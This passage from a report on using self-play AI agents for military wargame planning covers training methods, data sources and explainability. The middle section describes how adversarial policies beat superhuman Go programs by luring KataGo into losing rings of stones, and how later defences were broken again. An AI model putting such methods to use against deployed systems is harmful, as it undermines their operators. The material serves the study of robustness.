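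Goodman and colleagues describe three ways for an agent to handle what each unit knows. The simplest lets every unit use everything the commander knows, which ignores the limits on communication. The second has each unit decide using only what it can see, which is realistic for a company that has lost contact and needs less computing. The third treats sending a message as an action that carries a penalty, so the agent has to learn what is worth reporting. Without limits on what each unit knows, a central agent makes a version of the strategy fusion error with its own troops. For example, it might turn the seventh company south the moment the third company sees tanks, although neither the commander nor the seventh company has heard about them.

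Agents can learn to communicate through a narrow channel. Sokota and colleagues used the methods behind Ataraxos to set new records at Hanabi with two to five players. But hints in Hanabi are always true and arrive immediately, and nobody tries to block them. An agent trained with battlefield reports that work like those hints might send the reserve to help a company that Red destroyed five hours earlier.

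## Preparing for an enemy that adapts

Even if every unit's reports were complete and arrived immediately, Blue's best plan would depend on what Red does, and Red changes its behaviour in response to Blue. An agent's order may win for a week of training and then start to lose because the opponent has learned, even though no rule has changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a basic difficulty of training several agents together.

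### Training in circles

Suppose that new scouting leads the staff to revise Blue's chances of success at the two crossing sites:

| | Red defends north | Red defends south |
|---|---|---|
| Blue attacks north | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Blue attacks south | 0.7 | 0.4 |

A Blue agent that trains only against a Red defence in the north learns to attack in the south every time. If Red then moves its companies south, Blue's chance of success falls from 0.7 to 0.4, even though an attack in the north would now have a 0.9 chance.

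Letting Red learn as well doesn't solve the problem. Blue goes south, with a 0.7 chance of success, so Red moves south and cuts that chance to 0.4. Blue switches to the north and raises it to 0.9, Red follows and lowers it to 0.3, and Blue goes south again, which brings it back to 0.7. Every switch helps the side that makes it, but after a thousand switches neither side plays better than it did at the start. Blue ends up with whichever predictable plan it had when training stopped.

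Blue can escape by mixing, as it did when Red's guards were hidden. If it attacks north with probability $p$, Red gains nothing from either choice of defence when

$$0.3p + 0.7(1-p) = 0.9p + 0.4(1-p)$$

which gives $p = 1/3$. Blue then succeeds about 57 per cent of the time wherever Red defends. Red's best mixture is to defend north five times in nine.

Progress is also hard to measure when both sides are learning. Goodman and colleagues describe the "Red Queen" effect, in which a side plays better but gets no better results because its opponent is improving too. Blue's success rate could stay at 57 per cent for months while both sides improved greatly, or while both cycled through the same strategies. The staff would need fixed opponents, kept out of training, to tell which was happening.

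### Keeping old opponents in the pool

Fictitious self-play trains each new version of an agent against an equal mixture of all earlier versions of its opponent. In the river example, Blue's best reply is to attack in the south when more than five-ninths of the stored Reds defend the north, and in the north when fewer do. Red's best reply is to defend the north when more than a third of the stored Blues attack there. These shares gradually approach the equilibrium. But each stored Blue always attacks the same site, so the staff would have to pick one at random before the operation and keep the choice secret.

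Most games against a large pool teach the agent little, because the older opponents are much weaker, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out. Prioritised fictitious self-play therefore picks difficult opponents more often. Agent $A$ meets stored opponent $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(P[A \text{ beats } C])}$$

where the sum covers every opponent in the pool. If $f(x) = 1 - x$ and Blue beats three old Reds 90, 60 and 30 per cent of the time, it plays them in about 8, 33 and 58 per cent of its games.

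Designers can also add opponents that training would not produce. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains against its strongest past versions, a second pool of past versions that includes flawed ones, and hand-written players with faults such as too much aggression or caution. An officer could write similar Reds for the crossing, including one that commits its reserve too early.

### AlphaStar's league

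DeepMind found fictitious self-play insufficient for StarCraft II, partly because some strategies are harder to learn than others. An agent drops a difficult strategy before learning to play it well, so its opponents get no practice against it. A feint at the river that needs six well-timed orders could disappear from training this way, leaving Red's agent unprepared for feints.

The remedy was a league of agents with different jobs, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Main agents trained to beat everyone, using a mixture of ordinary and prioritised self-play. Main exploiters played only against the current main agents and looked for their weaknesses, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. An exploiter's trick didn't have to work against anyone else, because its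 purpose was to make the main agent fix the fault. The developers periodically reset the exploiters to make them look for new tricks.

The league had three main agents, one for each of the game's races, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each of these 12 agents trained on 32 of Google's AI chips for 44 days, and the league stored almost 900 players during training. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such chips cost $8 an hour each, which would put the cost of the computing at about $3.2 million.

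There is good evidence that this reduced cycling. The main exploiters did worse as training went on, while the main agents did better against opponents that the developers had kept out of training. Vinyals and colleagues also calculated the best mixture of all the stored players, and it gave little weight to old ones. But AlphaStar's human opponents didn't know they were playing it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches did not directly measure how easily people could exploit the agent by playing it repeatedly, as an enemy would over a campaign.

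Smaller organisations may struggle to copy the method. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes another StarCraft II agent, first tried AlphaStar's set-up with five agents. Its system generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30 of its speed.

### Growing a population

Policy-space response oracles, another population method, add one policy per side at a time. The program plays every stored Blue policy against every stored Red policy, records the results in a table, and uses the table to find each side's best mixture of policies. It then trains a new policy for each side against the other side's mixture, adds both to the table, and repeats.

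Suppose the river population starts with a Blue that attacks south and a Red that defends north. Blue has no better reply, but Red does, so the program adds a Red that defends south. It then adds Blue's best reply to that, which is to attack north. Those two additions complete the table, and solving it gives Blue's one-third mixture. No new policy can improve on that mixture, so the program stops.

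In a realistic game, each side has far more than two policies, and each reply requires a full training run, which could take another 69 days on the staff's 100 machines.

### When Blue and Red are different

In Go, the same network can play either colour, so in self-play an agent's opponent improves whenever the agent does. In the river crossing, Blue must load ferries under fire, while Red is dug in and has no ferries. A policy trained to play Blue is therefore of little use as a model of Red. Goodman and colleagues list this asymmetry among the reasons self-play is harder to use in wargames.

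The staff would therefore need two agents, and a pool of opponents for each. One agent may also learn much faster than the other. If an untrained Blue never gets across, Red can win without learning much. It may help to start with a weak Red, or to use the "win or learn fast" rule, which makes an agent learn faster while it is losing. The results are also harder to interpret. A Blue agent that wins 40 per cent of the time may be excellent at a very hard crossing, whereas the same record in a symmetric game would mean that it was weaker than its opponent.

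Fictitious self-play may also fail to settle at an equilibrium when the two sides have different aims. If Blue's reward counts civilian deaths and Red's counts only days of delay, one side's gain is no longer the other's loss.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

An agent that beats every opponent it has met can still have a weakness that none of them found. This is possible even in Go, where self-play should be most likely to produce robust agents because the game is symmetric, has fixed rules and gives both players full information. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go using self-play and search, without training against a league of other agents.

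In an early demonstration in 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a simulated robot football goalkeeper that fell to the ground and twitched, and a striker that was otherwise good at scoring could no longer score. The robots played below human level, so a more skilled striker might not have had this weakness.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network to predict its replies. The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo used no search. The researchers then blocked that trick with a rule and trained again.

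The second attacker lured KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which it plays far above human strength. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring. Yet the attacker was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs. Training it took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

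KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The old attacker then lost all 50 games against a network searching only 32 positions a move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to test later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In each case a newly trained attacker got through:

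| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91 per cent came from a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. The other attacks were variations on the ring, which people can easily counter once somebody has explained the idea. The networks had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule.

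The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games in the fourth row won only 4 per cent when its opponent searched 4,096 positions, although a different attacker still won 42 per cent at 65,536 positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a known attack takes far fewer resources than finding a new one. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so later versions may be stronger. Their results still show that an attacker who can practise against a fixed agent has a large advantage.

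Red would have that advantage if it captured a computer running Blue's agent. Without a copy, Red would have a harder time. The attacker trained on KataGo won only 6.1 per cent of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 per cent against a third, ELF OpenGo. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring trick by studying the games and won more than 90 per cent of the time against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Red's officers might likewise find a weakness by watching how Blue crosses rivers. Blue's best protection may be a commander who looks at the map, because even an amateur Go player can see the danger to the ring that KataGo misses.

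These results also make the recent success in Stratego less reassuring. Pim Niemeijer had only three weeks to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos. People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weaknesses before an automated attacker found them.

### A children's game that defeats self-play

Self-play fails in some games even without a clever attacker. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Writing the heap sizes in binary, one above another, shows who is winning. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11, with two 1s in each column, so the player about to move is losing.

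Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Nim (*Impartial Games*, 2022; final version in *Machine Learning*, 2026). With five heaps, the agent's network judged about 90 per cent of positions correctly. With seven heaps, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing, although the game has only 645,120 positions.

Nim is hard for neural networks to learn because removing a single counter can change which player can force a win, not because the enemy adapts. The difficulty also depends on the network's inputs. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* shows that a network that is given the previous position as well can learn a rule for restoring the balance. Most small changes in a wargame have small effects, so the Nim result is weak evidence of how well an agent would learn the crossing.

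Zhou and Riis distinguish between "champions" and "experts" in a way that also applies to military planning. A champion wins from the normal starting position, often by steering play towards situations it knows, while an expert finds the best move in any position that can arise. Their example of a champion is a fighter who is superb on open savanna and hopeless in the jungle, but always manages to fight on the savanna. Ratings and tournaments measure how well an agent performs as a champion, but an enemy who has studied Blue's agent will try to force it into situations it handles badly.

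### When weapons and rules change after training

So far in this section, Red has adapted within fixed rules, but in war the rules change too. Goodman and colleagues warn that a trained agent will probably perform badly after even slight changes, such as a new type of unit or a change in an existing unit's strength. Retraining from scratch each time could soon become unaffordable. OpenAI faced a mild version of this problem when updates to Dota 2 changed the game during training. It developed a method called "surgery" to continue training the existing network after a change.

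Conditions in Ukraine have changed faster than many agents could train. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, the rate was about 6 per cent. If each shot is independent, the chance of at least one hit from three shells fell from 97 to 17 per cent. An agent that needed the staff's 69 days of training would have started with the 70 per cent figure and finished about four weeks after the rate had dropped to 6 per cent.

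The staff could prepare for that change by varying the shell's accuracy from game to game during training. Preparing for something new is harder. Jamming also cut the radio links to small attack drones, so both armies began to fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect. Troops then hung nets over roads to stop the drones. A simulator built before the cables appeared would not have included these drones, and a pool of old opponents would never have used one.

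In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, an exercise costing about $250 million in which the enemy didn't act as expected. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the enemy force. He sent orders by motorcycle courier because Blue, the US force, expected to listen in on Red's communications. He then struck first with missiles and small boats, and the exercise's computers recorded 16 Blue ships sunk. The organisers restored the fleet and later restricted what Red could do, and Van Riper gave up his command in protest.

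The organisers had a reason to restore the ships, because thousands of real troops still had to carry out their part of the exercise. The simulated sinking also does not prove that the attack would have worked at sea, since the combat model may have been wrong about small boats. The restrictions on Red harmed the exercise more than restoring the ships did, because they removed the opponent who was testing Blue's ideas. A designer imposes a similar restriction before training begins by giving Red's agent only the actions that Blue expects.

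### Playing safe without a forecast

Game theory suggests that Blue needn't predict Red at all. The one-third mixture keeps Blue's chance at 57 per cent even if Red has studied all of Blue's past crossings. But by using it, Blue gives up a better chance when Red is predictable. If Red defends north nine times in ten, always going south would succeed 67 per cent of the time, though only until Red noticed. *AlphaExploitem* aims at that kind of gain in poker by training an agent to take advantage of flawed play.

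The guarantee against exploitation applies only to an exact equilibrium, and an agent trained towards one may still be far from it. In theory, idealised self-play reaches a strategy that nobody can exploit, but KataGo's training didn't reach one. Zhang and colleagues note that computing an equilibrium is generally intractable in complex games. Wang and colleagues suggest that methods designed to find an equilibrium, such as DeepNash's, may resist attack better than ordinary self-play, but they didn't test this.

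The 57 per cent holds whatever Red wants, because it comes from Blue's own results against every defence in the table. If the two sides share some aims, such as avoiding escalation, the mixture is still safe but may miss a chance to cooperate. If designers instead give the two agents different rewards and train them until neither can improve, the agents can also reach an equilibrium, but Blue may do badly if the real Red departs from its part in it.

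The guarantee also requires the table to include everything Red can do. Suppose Red has a new drone that is missing from the table, and using it holds Blue's chance of success to 20 per cent in the north and 60 per cent in the south. Against the drone, Blue's old mixture succeeds only 47 per cent of the time. If the staff learn about the drone and solve the table again, Blue should go north two times in nine, which raises its guaranteed chance to 51 per cent.

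## Finding data from real operations and human players

The staff can add a new drone to the table only if they have some idea of how crossings fare against it. Self-play can't supply that figure, because agents learn only what the simulator already contains. It has to come from records of what weapons and people actually did. The staff need such records for several purposes:

| Purpose | What each record has to contain |
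|---|---|
| Imitating good human players | What a commander could see, and the orders that followed |
| Modelling a particular enemy | The same, from that enemy's own officers |
| Calibrating the simulator, or setting its numbers to fit the evidence | The conditions of each engagement, and its result |

A record that suits one purpose may be useless for another. A log of every shot at the river would help the staff correct the simulator's loss rates, but it wouldn't show why the brigade commander chose the northern site.

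### The human games behind AlphaGo and AlphaStar

Early versions of AlphaGo learned to imitate 100,000 games between strong amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine (2017). Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar on 971,000 replays from a public archive of games by the top 22 per cent of StarCraft II players, teaching its network to predict each action from what the player could see. They then trained it further on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. In one match-up, this raised its win rate against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent from 87 to 96 per cent.

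AlphaStar relied on human games throughout its training. It was penalised when its choices moved away from those of a policy trained to imitate human players, and in some games it received extra reward for following a human player's build order. The human games kept it practising difficult strategies, such as building aircraft, that it would otherwise have dropped.

In a smaller test on one map, agents with all of this help from human data reached a rating of 1,540. Agents without human data reached 149, below the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent, which was rated 418. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, but Vinyals and colleagues call their use of human data critical.

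A StarCraft game contains thousands of actions, so AlphaStar's archive of human games held more than a billion examples. A staff can usually run only about three human games of the river crossing, which would yield 36 sets of Blue orders. An army that played the crossing once every working day would need nearly 3,900 years to play as many games as the archive held.

### Wargame records

The US Department of Defense has played many wargames, and after a 2015 directive it created a central repository for information about them. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) found the repository incomplete. Only games paid for by one fund had to be included. Officials complained that it was hard to navigate, lacked consistent reporting standards and could hold nothing classified above secret. Several wargaming officials had never heard of it, and others wrongly believed that nobody maintained it any more.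 The Army, the Navy and other organisations had their own systems, with no regular way of sharing data between them, and some results went unrecorded.

GAO recommended a department-wide approach with common reporting standards. The department agreed and funded a study, but as of December 2025 it had given GAO no update, and the recommendation remained open.

Secrecy limits how much better filing could help. The Joint Staff office that ran the repository defended the repository's value in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, but acknowledged that most game results are classified. Officials told GAO that outside firms had trouble getting classified information and that games designed without it could be less realistic. A company hired to train an AI agent would have the same trouble.

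The records also have the wrong form. The wargame data GAO describes is mainly final reports with findings and conclusions, and sometimes data on each side's forces. A program that learns by imitating players needs the map as the player saw it in each round and the orders the player then gave. A report might say that Blue crossed in the north and lost a third of its ferries, but leave out those maps and orders. Even a perfect log would include gambles that players take on the last turn, and an agent trained on it would copy them.

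### Exercises, past battles and commercial games

Live exercises produce much more detailed records. British troops train with the Tactical Engagement System, which simulates the effects of weapons. *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities and Risks for Defence & Wargaming* (Mouat, 2025) describes 30 years of stored data from the system's direct-fire part, including positions, movement, shots, hits, timings and weather. Mouat, an army major who commands the UK's Defence Modelling and Simulation School, warns that AI does not recognise when the data it is given is bad.

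Some of the faults are easy to see, though Mouat's slides don't list them. Nobody in an exercise expects to die, so soldiers may take risks they wouldn't take under real fire, and the hit rates may be too high. Friendly troops usually play the enemy. A separate simulator calculates the effects of artillery and other area weapons, so using its casualty figures for calibration would only match one model to another. The position data show where a platoon went but not what its commander knew or intended.

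Historical battle databases record real casualties, but they typically reduce each battle to one row giving the forces, terrain, losses and winner. That may help calibrate a simulator's overall loss rates, but an agent can't learn from it which orders to give during a battle. The sample is also skewed, because commanders choose which battles to fight. If attackers accept even odds only when they expect to achieve surprise, the database will make attacks at even odds look safer than they are.

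Commercial wargames could supply complete logs of orders. Goodman and colleagues list recorded play as a feature that matters for imitation, though they identified it too late to rate games on it. But hobbyists play for victory points and may reload a saved game after a bad result. If they play against the computer, the log contains no human Red. Logs also become outdated as publishers change the rules. AlphaStar's developers could take all their replays from five consecutive versions of StarCraft II because so many people play the game.

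### Combat data from Ukraine

Ukraine now has a large store of recent combat data that other countries can use. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes Avengers Labs, a platform with 5 million battlefield images labelled to show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Software trained on these images processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 per cent of enemy targets.

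Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Britain became the first foreign partner to secure access to the platform in August 2026. Ukraine had announced a similar arrangement with Germany in April. Mukhina (2026) writes in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British firms may train models on the images, but the data can't leave Ukraine's protected system.

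These images are much better suited to recognising targets than to planning, because a label identifies a tank but doesn't record who sent it there or why. At the river, the images could help the staff estimate how often a drone spots a Red company, which they need to know to judge where Red might be. The staff would still have to allow for what the cameras missed. If the missing 30 per cent of targets are mostly the best hidden, a model trained on the detected ones will underestimate how well Red hides.

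Many of the images come from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, whose other records may be more useful to planners. Ukrinform's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies training AI models using Brave1 Dataroom data* lists predicting enemy actions among the uses of AI within DELTA. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source as saying that Britain is considering the Avengers data for decision support as well as for identifying targets. The Ukrainian ministry also reports that DELTA logs more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day, but calibrating a weapon's accuracy would also require records of misses.

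Even a good model of the Russian army in 2026 might not fit another enemy, or the same army a year later. Mouat gives a political example of data going out of date overnight. After the Northern Ireland peace agreement of 10 April 1998, a system trained on earlier British data would still have treated Gerry Adams, the leader of Sinn Féin, as a terrorist rather than a politician.

### Why imitation breaks down

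Suppose the staff manage to collect 50 human crossings with full logs. That gives them 600 examples, each pairing an observation $o_i$ with the orders $a_i$ that followed. Supervised imitation, also called behavioural cloning, adjusts the policy to make the recorded orders as probable as possible:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{i=1}^{600} \log \pi(a_i \mid o_i)$$

It needs neither a reward nor a simulator.

One difficulty is that good commanders choose different plans. When 40 senior officers on a British staff course planned a relief operation in Somalia, their solutions varied widely, which Mouat thought made them much better. If half the recorded commanders crossed in the north and half in the south, a network trained on their decisions that chose each company's orders separately might be equally likely to send each company to either site. All 12 companies would then cross at the same site only about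 once in 2,000 games. AlphaStar's network received a summary of the human player's strategy as an extra input, which let it copy one strategy at a time.

A worse problem begins with the agent's first mistake. Skilled officers rarely leave four companies stranded on the far bank without ammunition, so the logs contain few examples of how to rescue them. An agent that strands them is in a situation it has never seen, where it is more likely to make another mistake. If it errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in each familiar round, and never recovers after its first error, the expected number of bad rounds out of $T$ is

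$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \approx \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

where the approximation holds when $\varepsilon T$ is small. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the agent would play 3.3 of the 12 rounds badly on average, compared with 0.6 if its mistakes stayed isolated. In a campaign of 360 decisions, it would get 341 wrong instead of 18. A real agent would sometimes recover, but the calculation explains how a policy can predict human orders accurately and still play badly.

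### Asking the expert again

DAGGER, short for "dataset aggregation", tackles this by collecting examples from the situations that the agent itself gets into. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published the method in 2011. At the river it would work like this:

1. Train a policy on the 600 human examples.
2. Let the policy play some simulated crossings, and save every situation it reaches.
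3. Ask an experienced officer what orders to give in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier examples, retrain on all of them, and repeat.

If the agent strands four companies, the officer shows it how to get them out, and the next version has an example to follow. Where recovery is possible, these corrections make the expected damage grow roughly in proportion to the number of rounds rather than to the square of that number.

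The method takes a lot of expert time. A thousand crossings contain 12,000 situations, and an officer who spent five minutes answering each one would need 1,000 hours. The method also needs a simulator to work out where the agent's mistakes lead.

The right expert for modeling Red would be a Red officer, but Blue is unlikely to have one. GAO found that some US wargaming guides recommend intelligence analysts to play the enemy, while others recommend operations experts because analysts may lack experience making realistic plans. With either group, DAGGER would train the agent to act as Blue thinks Red would act.

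AlphaStar avoided the need for an expert by using reinforcement learning to correct its imitation policy. In simplified form, it maximised

$$\text{expected result} - \beta\,D(\pi, \pi_{\text{human}})$$

where $D$ measures how far the agent's choices are from the imitation policy's, and $\beta$ sets the price of departing from it. With a high $\beta$, a Red agent would stay close to the recorded enemy even when that cost it games. A low $\beta$ would produce a stronger but less typical opponent. The staff could choose according to the purpose of the wargame, if they had enough records of Red to train the imitation policy in the first place.

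### Synthetic data

When real records run short, the staff can have scripts or agents play simulated crossings and train the AI on the logs. This synthetic data is complete and easy to produce, and it can include rare events such as a ferry sinking at night. But it reproduces the simulator's errors, and generating more data doesn't remove them.

Suppose Red actually sinks a ferry on 20 per cent of trips under fire, but the simulator uses a rate of 10 per cent. A model trained on 100,000 simulated trips would learn the simulator's rate almost exactly, and so would be wrong by about 10 percentage points. An estimate from only 25 real trips would typically be wrong by about 8 points, and more real trips would tend to improve it.

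Synthetic data is safer when the simulator supplies only the situations and someone else supplies the answers, as in DAGGER. The staff could also train the model first on synthetic crossings and then on the few real ones, as AlphaStar's developers finished with a small set of the best games. The real examples might correct the ferry losses, but the simulator's other errors would remain wherever the real examples didn't cover them.

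### Whether self-play makes human data unnecessary

The strongest evidence against needing all this data comes from Go. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules alone and at first placed stones at random. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports that it beat the original AlphaGo 100–0 after three days of training. It rediscovered much of established Go strategy and found new strategies. DeepMind (2017) argued that the method was stronger because the limits of human knowledge no longer constrained it. The recent Generals.io agent didn't need human games either, so a shortage of them doesn't by itself prevent superhuman play.

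Self-play does not help calibrate a combat model, whose rules are estimates of how weapons and soldiers behave. AlphaGo Zero did not have this problem because it trained on the actual rules of Go.

Self-play also doesn't produce an opponent that resembles a particular enemy. Suppose Blue considers a feint in the north before crossing in the south. The crossing succeeds 80 per cent of the time if Red sends its reserve north, and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Red's doctrine is to counter-attack the first landing, and its commanders send the reserve north nine times in ten, so the plan would work 74 per cent of the time. A Red agent that has met thousands of feints in self-play might send the reserve north only once in ten. The plan would then work 26 per cent of the time, and Blue's staff would probably reject it. More self-play wouldn't correct the figure, because the simulator's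 rules contain no information about the habits of Red's officers.

A few real records could at least expose the problem. Thirty cases in which Red's commanders either committed their reserve or held it back would be far too few to train an agent, but they could test one if the staff kept them out of the training data. If a model of Red predicted 24 of the 30 correctly, the staff could be fairly sure it had captured something real about Red's decisions, since coin tosses would do that well less than once in 1,000 attempts.

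## Explaining a recommended plan and earning a commander's trust

The staff run a search using a tested model of Red. The recommended plan is for one battalion to feint in the north while the other two cross in the south. The brigade commander asks the staff to explain why.

Writers disagree about how well an AI must explain its plan to the staff. In their 2020 survey, Goodman and colleagues called explainability "desirable rather than essential". Others treat it as a condition of use. Ezra Sidran told a 2025 wargaming conference that commanders in the field don't want AI to second-guess them. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* quotes the typical reply that a commander can't act on such advice "unless I can connect it to my own experience".

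Both views can be right, because they concern different people. The survey's end-user is the wargame analyst, who can compare two bridging vehicles over 5,000 crossings and measure which does better without knowing why the agent turned left on one crossing. The commander will make this crossing only once. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) argue that an agent's overall record isn't enough for someone who is responsible for a particular case and has to decide whether to rely on the agent this time.

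### Ways to examine a recommendation

A saliency map marks the inputs that most affect a neural network's output. One way to make such a map is to alter the inputs one at a time and record how far the output moves:

$$S_i = \left|\,Q(s,a) - Q(s^{(i)},a)\,\right|$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the network's estimate of the total future reward from giving order $a$ in situation $s$, and $s^{(i)}$ is the same situation with input $i$ altered. At the river, the map might highlight the hexes behind the northern ridge, where drones have seen three Red companies. The staff would learn that the sightings affect the estimate, but not whether they raise or lower it, or why.

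Reward bars split the estimate by aim. The designer trains a separate network for each kind of reward $c$, and the agent adds up the results:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

With the weights that matched the commander's ranking earlier (170 points for the bridge, 3 for each Red vehicle destroyed and −4 for each Blue vehicle lost), the bars for the recommended plan and its closest rival might be:

| Plan | Bridge | Red vehicles | Blue vehicles | Total |
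|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feint north, cross south | 126 | 15 | −112 | 29 |
| Cross at both sites | 85 | 45 | −120 | 10 |

The southern plan ranks higher mainly because it is more likely to take the bridge (74 per cent against 50). A commander who mostly wants to wear Red down can see that the other plan would do that better.

A more direct test is to change one input and run the agent again. For an agent that attacks a ship, Goodman and colleagues suggest that analysts could replace the ship's weapon with another type and see whether the agent still attacks. If the staff at the river delete the northern sightings and the recommendation switches to the north, the plan depends on those sightings. If the recommendation stays the same, the result is harder to interpret. When a drone and a patrol both report the same armour, deleting one report may make no difference, even though deleting both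 would send the brigade north.

An agent that uses tree search also keeps a record of the alternatives it tried. Suppose the staff used all 6,400 simulated crossings that they can run before the operation:

| Blue's opening orders | Simulated crossings | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Feint north, cross south | 4,000 | 74% |
| Cross at both sites | 1,600 | 50% |
| The other 62 choices | 800 in total | 30% on average |

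Tree search gives more runs to orders that keep doing well, so a high run count indicates repeated success in the simulator. A low count is weaker evidence of failure, because a good order could have lost its first few crossings through bad luck. The other 62 choices got about 13 runs each, which leaves a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

The next level of the tree contains Red's replies. After the feint, Red sent its reserve north in 3,600 of the 4,000 crossings. Blue succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the reserve moved and 20 per cent when it stayed. The plan therefore depends on Red moving its reserve, and an intelligence officer can judge how likely that is without knowing anything about neural networks. An agent like AlphaStar, which used no search, produces no such tree.

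Any officer can follow a replay of the plan, but the choice of replays matters. The southern plan failed in 1,040 crossings, and a commander who watches only successful runs won't see how it fails. Goodman and colleagues want wargames to record each run in enough detail for analysts to find unusual ones, which are easy to miss among thousands. Even with those records, a replay doesn't explain why the agent gave an order, only what happened afterward.

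All of these methods work inside the simulator. An explanation can be accurate about the agent and still be wrong about the river.

### Whether explanations help people judge an agent

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested saliency maps and reward bars on 124 people with no training in AI, most of whom had played strategy games. The participants watched an agent choose targets in a simple tank game. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third reward bars, and a fourth both. Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing it, and at the end they described how the agent made its choices.

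Only the group given both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group given none. The reward bars also revealed a fault in the agent, which expected heavy penalties for hitting friendly forts even when it attacked enemies, because it had sometimes fired at random during training. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the bars.

Explanations did less to help people predict the agent's choices. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, no group did better than guessing. At three other decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. Some people with both explanations had tried to take everything into account, when a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy" gave the right answer. That group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. A military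 staff with six hours between orders could have the same trouble.

In work funded by DARPA's explainable AI programme, Khanna and colleagues tested whether a routine for using an explanation would help people find faults in an agent's reasoning. They adapted the after-action review, a debriefing method that the US Army devised to assess human decisions. Sixty-five strategy-game players with no AI training looked for faults as they watched an agent lose a custom StarCraft II game. Everyone saw the same part of the agent's search tree, which showed the enemy replies it predicted and its estimated chances of winning. For each decision they examined, 33 of the players had to say what the agent had done, why, and what they would change, and then work through the tree row by row. The other 32 only had to say what the agent had done, and they could search the tree as they liked.

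The tree contained ten known faults. In one, the agent predicted two new units from a building that can produce only one per round. In another, it predicted a chance of winning of over 99 per cent for one order and 0.1 per cent for a nearly identical one.

| | With the review routine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
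| Share of reports that were real faults | 18% | 12% |

The routine nearly tripled the number of faults people found, and DARPA extended the team's funding by a year, according to Oregon State University. But people using it still missed more than three-quarters of the faults. They also had advantages that a military staff would lack: they knew the agent was going to lose, their only task was to find problems, and the researchers had exaggerated some faults to make them easier to notice. Officers who know the ground might do better, but they have less reason to look for faults in a plan that wins 74 per cent of its simulated crossings.

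Researchers sometimes also count higher trust as a success. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people, designed to test whether explanations help people find the cause of an agent's failure and whether the explanations increase trust. In *ReShap* (2026), participants use an explanation to work out an agent's next action, and in a separate task they rate their trust in agents on a five-point scale.

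The difference matters to a commander. Suppose that 80 of an agent's 100 plans are sound and 20 are flawed, and that without explanations the commander accepts half of each:

| | Sound plans accepted | Flawed plans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 10 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 18 |
| Informative explanation | 72 | 4 |

Both kinds of explanation make the commander more willing to accept the agent's plans, so they might score equally on a trust survey, but only the informative kind helps the commander reject bad plans.

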